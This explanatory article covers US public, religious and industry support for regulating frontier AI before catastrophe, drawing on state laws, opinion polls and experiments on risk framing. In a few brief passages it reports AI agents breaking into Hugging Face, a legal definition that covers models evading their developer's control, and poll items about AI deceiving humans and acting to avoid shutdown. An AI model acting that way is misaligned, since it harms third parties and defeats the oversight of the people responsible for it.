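# Support for regulating AI before catastrophic harm: the public, religious leaders and AI developers

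## What it means to regulate AI before harm occurs

Preventive regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means binding rules that apply to developers before their systems have done serious damage. Governments already regulate aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations this way. The dispute is over whether they should do the same for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, Congress had passed no such law by the autumn of 2026, but a few states, including California and New York, had passed their own. Opinion surveys find that large majorities support rules of some kind. Religious leaders and several of the companies that build the models have also called for rules. Supporters differ over which rules they want, and some want them much more strongly than others.

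The catastrophic harms feared in this debate include mass deaths, the failure of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and a lasting loss of human control over AI. A law needs a definition that a court can apply. The State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), usually known as SB 53, defines a risk as catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if one incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The threshold for casualties is lower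 than what most people picture as a catastrophe, since a single airliner can carry several times 50 people. The definition is also narrow, because it excludes harms that no single incident would cause, such as mass unemployment, however severe.

Aviation regulation is preventive when an authority certifies a new aircraft design before any airline may carry passengers in it, and reactive when families sue after a crash. Lawsuits can also help prevent harm, because a manufacturer that expects to pay for crashes has a reason to build carefully. American AI developers already face such lawsuits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes a class action against the developer OpenAI over a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The plaintiffs invoke a California computer-fraud statute and argue that the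 agents' autonomy is no defence. Lawsuits like this may well deter carelessness over ordinary break-ins. They are less effective against catastrophes, because no company can pay for damage worth more than the company itself, and compensation after a pandemic would not undo the harm.

### From a pledge to a ban

Between doing nothing and forbidding the technology lie several quite different measures, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

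| Measure | What developers must do | What happens to a model that looks dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pledge | Keep a public promise, with no legal penalty for breaking it | The company decides |
| Transparency law | Publish safety plans or test results and report incidents | The company decides, but outsiders can see more of its reasons |
| Compulsory testing | Submit models to an outside body | The state can block or withdraw it |
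| Licensing | Get the state's permission before training or releasing a model | It stays on the shelf unless the state grants a licence |
| Pacing | Slow the growth of capabilities without halting it | It arrives later, with more time to prepare |
| Pause | Halt training or release of more capable models, for a set time or until a condition is met | Work on it stops until the pause ends |
| Ban | Never build the systems that the ban covers | Nobody may lawfully build it |

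"Support for regulation" can mean support for any of the measures in this table. Someone who wants companies to publish their safety plans and someone who wants all training to stop will both answer yes to "Should the government regulate AI?"

The ranking is rough because it mixes how much a measure restricts companies with whether the law compels it. A voluntary agreement among companies to slow down would restrict them more than a compulsory test does. Sources also use the labels differently. In the survey behind the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the option presented as an outright ban was a pause by the table's definitions, because it barred systems more powerful than today's only until research proves them safe.

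The United States already has both the pledge and the transparency law. In September 2026 six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the pledge, a White House document promising internal controls and independent audits. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies later agreed that each would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Londono (2026), writing for the free-market Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the document as a path toward self-regulation, though with questions left open.

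SB 53 carries penalties and applies most heavily to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that there are about five to eight of them. These developers must publish a safety plan and follow it, publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments bring it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier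 AI Developers* (2026).

A developer in California can still publish an alarming assessment of a model and release the model the same day. Compulsory testing would close that gap. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes such testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, modeled on aircraft certification.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Arguments about when to regulate a new technology usually come back to a problem that the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that while a technology is young and easy to control, people know too little about its harms to justify controlling it, but by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

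*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that a society needs both knowledge of a risk and the power to act on it, and that these tend to arrive at different times. Early technologies keep changing, and many of their effects appear only when people use them at scale. By then, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and will resist changes to it. The article gives the example of cars, millions of which were polluting the air before anyone started cleaning them up.

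The same article gives a fairly positive account of the record since 1980. Civil aviation and nuclear power, which both carry a small chance of a terrible accident, have done far better than the dilemma would predict. Engineers could build in several layers of protection. The danger was concentrated in a limited number of facilities or in standardised designs, competent organisations ran them, and almost everyone agreed that they needed strict control. The hard cases have been risks with unfamiliar causes, risks that depend heavily on how people behave, and technologies whose capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined.

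Frontier AI's capabilities are extremely diffuse, but only a handful of companies train the largest models, so an inspector would know where to go. By Collingridge's reasoning, the same concentration may make AI harder to redirect, because many small units leave more room to change course than a few huge ones that rely on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Genus and Stirling recount that he did not think the dilemma hopeless, and that his remedies included keeping several technical options open and choosing paths that a society can later correct.

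### Acting early or waiting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which drew on more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the problem governments face when AI capabilities grow quickly but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

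The case for acting early rests mainly on irreversibility. Regulators started late on car exhaust and caught up, but the *UCLA Law Review* article concedes that catching up counts as success only where there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage. Catastrophic harm fails that condition more or less by definition. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also point out that calls for better evidence served to play down urgency and protect the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985. They argue that the first rules should produce evidence by making it easier to identify and study the risks, because a government that demands proof but does nothing to gather it could wait indefinitely.

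The case for waiting begins with what regulators don't know. If nobody can yet say which failures matter, a law will probably name the wrong ones, and legislatures amend laws slowly. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review essay on the global governance of AI, recalls that early attempts to regulate cyber activities sometimes overreached. AI policy has already aged badly once. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that technological advances and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier report by the House's own AI task force. (An advocate of early action could take the same episode as proof that Congress is too slow to wait for certainty.)

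Rules written with poor information waste compliance effort. Amodei describes this problem from inside Anthropic, whose voluntary safety policy set requirements for future models in advance. He says that with a rigid list, 95% of compliance effort will very likely go to items of little importance, while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. The 95% figure seems to be an illustration rather than a measurement, and it comes from a company that would have to comply. The problem is still plausible, and statutes are far harder to rewrite than a company's own policy.

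Rules would also delay AI's benefits. The AI Policy Institute lists the ones sceptics cite: faster drug discovery, wider access to legal and medical advice, small firms able to work at a scale once reserved for large ones, and a lead over China. The harm from delay is real but easy to overlook. If a rule makes a drug arrive two years late, the patients who die waiting for it don't know that the rule was the reason.

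Much of the disagreement is about whether governments can learn what to regulate by waiting. They can if small accidents reliably come before large ones, but waiting helps very little if the first serious failure could itself be the catastrophe. The harm from regulating mistakenly also depends on the measure. A misguided disclosure rule creates needless paperwork, whereas a misguided ban could delay medical progress by years, so a person can consistently think the evidence is good enough for SB 53 and much too thin for a pause.

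### How to read a poll

A poll estimates what a population thinks from the answers of a small sample. If the sample is random, the size of the likely error follows from arithmetic. For a share near 50%, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of people who answered. The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. For a random sample of 1,007 the formula gives about ±3.1 percentage points. The institute reported ±4.2.

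Weighting probably accounts for the difference. When a sample contains too few people from some group, the pollster counts each of them more heavily. Suppose 20 of 100 respondents belong to a group that makes up half the population. Each of the 20 then counts as 2.5 people and each of the other 80 as 0.625. The weighted sample matches the population, but half of the result depends on 20 people. Statisticians express the lost precision as an effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. In this example it is 64, so the 100 interviews are only as precise as 64 equally weighted ones. A margin of ±4.2 points implies an effective sample of about 545, a little over half of the 1,007 respondents. The institute weighted by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks.

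Estimates for subgroups are less precise. The survey included roughly 339 Republicans, for whom the margin of error would be about ±5 points before weighting and ±7 if weighting reduced precision as much for them as for the whole sample. A five-point gap between the parties could easily be due to chance.

These calculations assume random selection, but the respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. Weighting can correct the share of graduates or women in the sample, but the results will still be biased if people who join survey panels feel differently about AI from otherwise similar people who don't. The institute had the polling firm YouGov repeat some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers. This is only partly reassuring, because YouGov also relies on a panel of volunteers.

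Question wording affects poll results at least as much as sampling does. Many people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads, especially if they haven't thought about the subject, so agree/disagree questions often overstate support. A forced-choice question also presents the opposing view and makes people pick between the options. In the institute's survey, 82 to 86% agreed with three statements about keeping AI under control, while 62 to 78% chose oversight over a lighter approach in five forced-choice questions. The questions covered different things, so the format can't explain the whole gap.

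The fairness of a forced-choice question depends on the alternative it offers, which the sponsor writes. The institute says it paired each option with the strongest objection to it, but the institute also chose those objections. It did publish the full wording, which is the first thing to look for in any poll from an organisation with an interest in the subject.

Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, regardless of which side they take. Someone can favour compulsory testing without considering it when voting. A politician may worry more about 10% of voters who would change their vote over an issue than about 80% who hold an opinion that lightly. Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name the most important problems facing the country, or to rank AI against prices and health care. The institute asked whether AI will become a more important issue,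 which measures what people predict about others, not how much AI matters to them.

### Surveys, religious leaders and companies

A good survey measures a population's views, including those of the many people who have never given AI much thought. A religious leader, such as a pope writing about AI, speaks for a tradition of moral teaching. The pope's words carry weight with Catholics whether or not most of them already agree, but they are poor evidence of what Catholics think. A poll of Catholics would be equally poor evidence of what the Church teaches.

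AI companies have a stake in the rules. Governments listen to them because they know more about their models than anyone else does, but that advantage also makes listening risky. The usual worry is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they govern, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring to US federal agencies, cites earlier research on information capture, a form of regulatory capture in which regulated parties gain control over decisions by submitting large amounts of technically complex material. A company that asks for regulation may be sincere and may still profit from it. Its support is more telling when the rule would limit the company's own power, such as its right to decide for itself when a model is ready for release.

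## American voters asked to choose between rules

Most polls on AI simply ask whether people support a proposal. A few pollsters have first presented Americans with the case against a rule, or asked them to choose between it and an alternative. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland goes furthest. It briefs respondents on a proposal, shows them arguments on both sides, and asks how convincing each one is before asking for a decision. Experts from each side of the debate review the material beforehand.

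The Maryland team questioned 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025 for the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including that so much caution would hurt innovation and that private companies can deal with risks faster than the government can. More people, between 77% and 84%, found the arguments in favour convincing, including that preventing harm is better than reacting after significant harm has happened. At least 36% must have found arguments on both sides convincing (77 plus 59, minus 100). In the end, 79% favoured making AI programs pass a government test before use, down from 81% in 2024. Support was 84% among Republicans and 81% among Democrats, so it must have been below 79% among people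 who belong to neither party.

The test, as worded in *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), would cover AI that makes decisions about people in areas such as healthcare, banking, housing and employment. It was not a test for frontier models. It would check whether the AI breaks rules, is biased or has security holes, and the wording didn't mention engineered viruses or loss of control. The wording also compared the approach to the testing of new drugs, which probably increased support.

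Hearing both sides may have had little effect on the 2025 result. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) reports that 78% of 2,509 adults were in favour when the same team asked them a similar question in February 2026. It describes briefings and arguments as features of the team's earlier surveys, so these respondents probably answered without them. If hearing the objections turned people against regulation, the 2025 figure should have been clearly lower than the 2026 one. But the surveys were six months apart, and a shift in opinion could have masked an effect.

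The Maryland team wants public opinion to have more weight in Congress and looks for common ground between the parties, but it doesn't campaign for AI rules. It chose the 2026 questions because the proposals in them had already won majorities in both parties, so the bipartisan agreement it found on 106 policies was partly guaranteed in advance.

### Standards, a ban or nothing

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The first policy was mandatory standards requiring companies to build in guardrails against extreme risks, including bioweapons and AI that evades human control. The second was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's. The third was no regulation, under which only users would be responsible for illegal acts. Voters preferred the standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They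 preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

If the same people answered all three questions, at least 44% picked standards both times they could. Support for the ban was much less settled, as 63% chose it over the unregulated option but only 21% chose it over standards. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as more a rejection of the unregulated option than a call for prohibition, which seems right. A poll that offered only the ban and the unregulated option would make Americans look keen on a ban.

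The institute found the same pattern with data centres. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% wanted to keep new data centres out of their community. When the alternative included guardrails, 38% wanted to keep them out and 47% preferred the alternative. The guardrails included job protections such as retraining as well as protections against extreme risks, so it is impossible to tell which kind of protection people were choosing.

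The full wording in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that only some questions included the strong objections the institute says it used. The three questions on standards, a ban and no regulation contain no warning that standards might slow innovation or that a ban might delay new medicines. The table lists the eight questions the institute uses to measure support for federal oversight.

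| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the lighter option | Not sure | Did the wording include a case against oversight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% | No |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% | Yes |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 12% | Yes |
| Formal review before release or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% | Yes |
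| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% | No |
| A formal review process | 65% | 19% | 15% | Yes |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | 14% | Yes |
| Government testing for national-security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% | Yes |

Support ranged from 59% to 71% when the question included an argument against oversight. The 78% figure came from a question with no objection and a very weak alternative. The institute attributes the 19-point spread to framing and concedes that the size of the majority depends on the question. But the eight questions also describe different policies, so the spread reflects differences in policy as well as wording. The questions about the two bans are better tests of framing because each ban stayed the same while the alternative changed. Support for one ban shifted by 19 points, and support for the other shifted by 42.

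The row comparing required and voluntary review is probably the most useful for lawmakers. As the Miami Herald noted, President Trump signed an order on 2 June asking developers to submit models voluntarily, and the institute began polling eight days later. Respondents preferred a legal requirement by almost three to one. Voters under 35 were much less sure, and only 50% chose it.

Support also seems to depend on who would hold the power. The least popular proposal was for government experts to test models by arrangement with the companies, and its wording included a warning about government influence over private firms. Among Republicans, 65% backed it, compared with only 56% of Democrats. The bill in Congress had 72% support in both parties. Democrats may have been reluctant to trust testing run by the Trump administration, since 86% of them strongly disapproved of the president. That can't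 be the whole explanation, because more Democrats than Republicans chose government-led standards over company-led ones.

Stating an objection can greatly reduce support for international rules. The institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards, and included the argument that China would carry on without restrictions. Overall, 55% said yes, as did 49% of Republicans. In February, the Maryland team asked about a treaty to regulate large-scale AI without including an objection, and 77% supported it, as did 78% of Republicans. The samples and policies differ, but the wording probably explains at least part of the 29-point gap among Republicans. Mentioning China doesn't always have this effect. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development, and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like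 China. Voters seem more willing to accept caution at home than an agreement that restricts the United States but not China.

The AI Policy Institute ran surveys in competitive districts and states in January 2026, and its *New Polling* (2026) states that voters "want lawmakers to act". The institute calls its research independent, but it also publicises the results as a case for legislation.

### Who should have the final say

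The highest figures come from Verasight, a polling firm with no obvious stake in the answer. It questioned 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). Some 89% supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, and 89% supported independent review before deployment. The survey also found that 81% would let the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". The parties were within four points of each other on all three measures, according to Verasight's write-up, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

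These questions didn't let people say they were unsure, but another question in the same survey did. Verasight asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety, and 49% chose the government, 15% chose the companies, and 35% weren't sure. Among those who chose a side, 77% chose the government, close to the 81% who would let it block a release. So perhaps a third of the public has no settled view on this, and a support-or-oppose question counts most of them as supporters. The phrase "found to pose a risk" probably also raised support, because it assumes the risk has been established, which is what a company and a regulator would argue about.

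Many Americans are suspicious of rules that the industry proposes. When asked why AI companies propose regulations, 43% said mainly to benefit themselves, by favouring established firms and blocking competition. Only 9% said mainly to protect the public, 15% thought the motives were equally mixed, and 33% didn't know. Verasight also asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, while the two were in a public dispute over one. More people chose the government (30%) than Anthropic (14%), but 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion.

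Verasight sponsored its own survey, as it notes in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). It sells surveys to universities, news organisations and large companies, so it benefits from attention. That gives it a reason to prefer striking results, but no reason to favour either side.

MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 survey by different pollsters, 74% of voters wanted a new bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The Harris Poll and HarrisX ran the survey with Harvard's Center for American Political Studies, as part of a monthly series. Both firms belong to Stagwell, a marketing group that describes its business as "transforming marketing through AI", so if anything the result goes against its commercial interest in AI's growth.

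The description comes from a Harris Poll (2026) notice about another survey. "Bipartisan" is also an appealing word, and the regulator it describes doesn't exist yet, so voters have no record to judge it by.

Most respondents in the Fox News poll wanted AI regulated, but they split over which existing institution should do it: 28% chose the tech industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Only about one in ten wanted no regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, found that the most trusted regulators were independent experts from outside government and the industry.

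### Slow development and an immediate pause

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, has the clearest interest in the results of any sponsor here. It commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. Only 5% wanted development as quickly as possible.

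Respondents rated each approach separately and could support as many as they liked. At least 37% must have supported both the slow development and the pause, which are compatible because someone could want a pause first and slow development afterwards. Other combinations are harder to reconcile. In the full results, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the three most popular approaches included both regulation like that of pharmaceuticals and regulation like that of software, although governments control drugs far more strictly than software. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

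A majority of respondents still favored caution when separately asked to pick a single position. On "expert-level" AI, which the pollster described as systems that match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, 17% said nobody should ever develop it and 40% said to wait until it is proven safe and controllable. For "superhuman" AI, those two answers totaled 64%.

Support for holding back AI development shrinks when mandatory standards are the alternative. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. Only 21% chose a ban over mandatory standards. The ban would have made it illegal to build anything more powerful than today's systems, which is a wider category than AI smarter than humans. Even so, many people who agree that companies should wait for proof of safety evidently don't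 want a law that stops work in the meantime, at least when they can have strict rules instead.

### Present harms and future catastrophe

American voters don't seem to care mainly about AI harms they can already see. In the Maryland results of February 2026, which come from one national sample, 77% supported a treaty to regulate large-scale AI, about the same as the 78% who supported a government test for AI that decides on things like loans and hiring. Labels on deepfakes had more support, at 86%, but they require very little of anyone. The comparison is rough because the treaty isn't purely about catastrophe.

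Verasight asked Americans about their worries instead of rules. It found 47% very concerned about job losses, 48% about AI helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, 51% about large cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids, and 46% about AI that humans can no longer control or shut down. Only 25% were very concerned about falling behind China. Americans may take catastrophic risks as seriously as ordinary ones, or they may feel a general unease about AI and give roughly the same answer whichever harm is listed. The figures fit both explanations. If the second is right, support for preventive regulation depends less on any particular catastrophe than its advocates suppose.

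People are firmer about decisions that affect them personally. Nearly three-quarters of adults have used a major AI tool, but fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. This doesn't measure support for a law, since someone who wants a human to review loan applications might leave that to the bank.

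### Do the questions create the opinions?

A sceptic could object that most respondents had no view on pre-release testing until a pollster described it, and guessed their answers on the spot. The number of unsure people in Verasight's survey is good evidence for this. So is the survey's experiment on a proposal to make AI companies transfer half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Half the respondents read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the other half read only that "a Senator" had. With the name, Republican support fell from 59% to 48%, more than chance would usually explain. Overall support fell from 69% to 64%, about as much as chance could produce. A firmly held opinion on public ownership shouldn't depend on a name. Support for AI safety rules could be just as vulnerable once a well-known politician adopts them.

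Stable results over time are only weak evidence against the objection. Maryland's figures of 81%, 79% and 78% over two years could reflect lasting opinions, but they could equally come from people with no prior view who react the same way each time they read a similar question.

The Future of Life Institute found that 71% of people who scored high on knowledge of AI's capabilities wanted expert-level AI never built or held back until proven safe, against 45% of low scorers. This suggests that support for restrictions doesn't come from ignorance, but the score partly measures concern. The correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and that it can act to avoid being shut down, so people who believed AI was dangerous earned points for that belief. People's ratings of their own knowledge suggest the opposite pattern, since 46% of self-described advanced or expert users supported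 unrestricted development.

At least some of the demand for AI rules exists before a pollster brings it up. Between 23 March and 3 April 2026, the firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults to speak into a microphone about how they felt about AI, without suggesting any answers. Lack of regulation was among the most common worries in its *Focus Poll* (2026), alongside job losses and misinformation.

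Support for specific measures is much weaker. When a Vanderbilt University poll asked a plain question about regulating AI, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats were in favour, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). Both figures are far below Verasight's 89% for independent review. Results also depend on the sample. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that voters favour regulation more than non-voters do, and the AI Policy Institute polls only likely voters. In early June 2026 Verasight gave adults a list of policies and asked them to tick every one they would want from state or federal lawmakers. Only 8.7% ticked doing nothing, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), but the most popular policy, a tax on AI that would pay a dividend to the public, got just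 39.9%.

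## Experiments on whether nearer risks raise support for action

Experiments can test whether people would want stricter rules if they thought the danger was closer, which a single poll can't show. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different forecasts, then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise alike, so a difference in their answers too large to be chance can be attributed to the forecasts. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced (UC Merced) and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University ran the closest test so far, although its subject was unemployment.

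### Job loss dated to 2026, 2030 or 2060

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups read short texts in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many occupations, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. Each group's text gave a different year for the arrival of this "transformative AI" (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group received no timeline. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), respondents then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, said how confident they were, and rated their worry about job loss. They also said whether they supported several government responses, including limits on automation, retraining, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) and more funding for AI research.

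The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) states that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were not affected.

The university's account of the study is inconsistent about whether nearer dates increased worry. One passage says shorter timelines made people "slightly more anxious" about losing their jobs. Another says the difference in alarm between people who read about imminent breakthroughs and those given distant dates was not statistically significant, and a third says only the 2060 text significantly raised worry. The study's abstract contradicts the first passage, reporting that reading a forecast made people modestly more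 concerned but that a nearer date generally didn't add to the concern.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 2060 frightened people more than 2026 did. One text can pass the threshold for statistical significance while another narrowly misses it, even if their true effects are the same. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had some 610 people. For a yes-or-no question with answers near 50%, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would then be

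$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{610}+\frac{0.25}{610}}\approx 0.056$$

or 5.6 percentage points. So the experiment is good evidence that timing has no large effect on support for these policies, and weak evidence against an effect of two or three points.

The study tested job loss and policies that mostly cushion it, not catastrophe or safety rules. A government can retrain people after they lose their jobs, but compulsory testing of a dangerous model is useful only if it happens before release. A near date is therefore a better reason to support preventive regulation than to support retraining, and people might respond to it more strongly. But they might respond less if they find the catastrophe hard to believe.

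The experiment also predates today's AI systems, and the nearest date it used, 2026, is almost over. American opinion has moved since the experiment. *Support for AI Development (2024)*, a project that measures US opinion daily, recorded a fall in average support for developing AI from +1.5 to +0.5 on its scale over 25 months.

### Why the date mattered so little

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. It holds that people think of distant events abstractly and of near ones concretely. By this reasoning, people would think of job loss in 2060 as a vague social trend, but job loss in 2026 would make them think of a particular employer and next month's rent. The concrete version should worry them more and so make them want the government to act.

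Contrary to expectations, nearer dates didn't generally raise worry, and when reading a forecast did raise it, whatever the date, support for the policies stayed the same. Menon and Zhang note that other research has also found that making people feel closer to a risk does not necessarily increase their support for policies against it. The theory is partly consistent with this, because it also holds that people judge distant plans by whether the goal is attractive and near ones by whether they are practical. Someone who expects mass unemployment within two years may wonder whether anyone could set up a national retraining scheme by then.

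A simpler explanation is that people didn't believe the nearer forecasts. According to UC Merced, the researchers suggested that the 2060 forecast may have seemed more credible than claims of imminent disruption. UC Merced also reports that the texts didn't meaningfully change people's estimates of when job losses would occur. I think this is the experiment's most important limitation for the question of timing, because people read about different dates without coming to believe them. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that they didn't test how credible people found the forecasts or what people believed about AI's economic trade-offs.

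Some respondents may instead have learned nothing new, because many Americans in 2023 already expected very capable AI within a few years, as the survey evidence below shows. A forecast for 2030 would not have alarmed them. Alternatively, people's views of automation may not depend much on dates. GovAI's *Trend across time*, part of an older study of American attitudes, reported that Americans did not think disruption to the labour market would increase with time.

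### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics think talk of distant catastrophe is harmful because it draws attention away from bias, misinformation and other damage that AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran the first in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

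Participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that writing style wouldn't influence the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

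The table shows the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines. Figures in brackets are p-values adjusted for the large number of tests, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant. A dash means the article's main text gives no estimate.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
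| The same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

If reading about catastrophe distracted people from immediate harms, the estimates for those harms would be negative, but only one is. It narrowly misses significance and didn't recur in the larger June experiment. In the February experiment, headlines about extinction instead made AI seem more capable of immediate harm as well. Participants also consistently thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

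This is fairly strong evidence of how a few headlines affect individuals immediately after reading, but it doesn't show how years of coverage affect a newsroom or a regulator's budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models (2026)*, a review, accepts that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the question open for institutions, including how they allocate funding and regulatory attention. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI governance in the May experiment, but the article's main text doesn't report the result. The headlines' effect on perceived risk therefore can't be treated as an effect on support for rules.

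A message can also be close to people's lives without giving a date. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about different AI risks on 1,063 people to find out what would move the public to act. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* reports that risks to jobs and to children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and that existential risk performed worst in every demographic group. Construal level theory also treats social distance and improbability as kinds of distance, so this result fits the theory better than Menon and Zhang's does. But the messages described different harms, and parents may care more about children's safety than about extinction for reasons unrelated to distance.

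### An evening at Harvard

A longer argument may have more effect than a headline. On 11 March 2026 about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Nate Soares, its co-author and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions after that. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

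The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because people chose among seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose by about six points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The 15 people who had heard or read only a little about the subject changed their estimates most, with nine raising them and none lowering them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

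Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. When YouGov put the same statement to US voters in July 2023, 70% agreed. People who attend an evening talk with that title are not typical. The study also had no control group, one of its two authors was the speaker, and attendees may have felt some pressure to agree after hearing Soares, although they answered anonymously.

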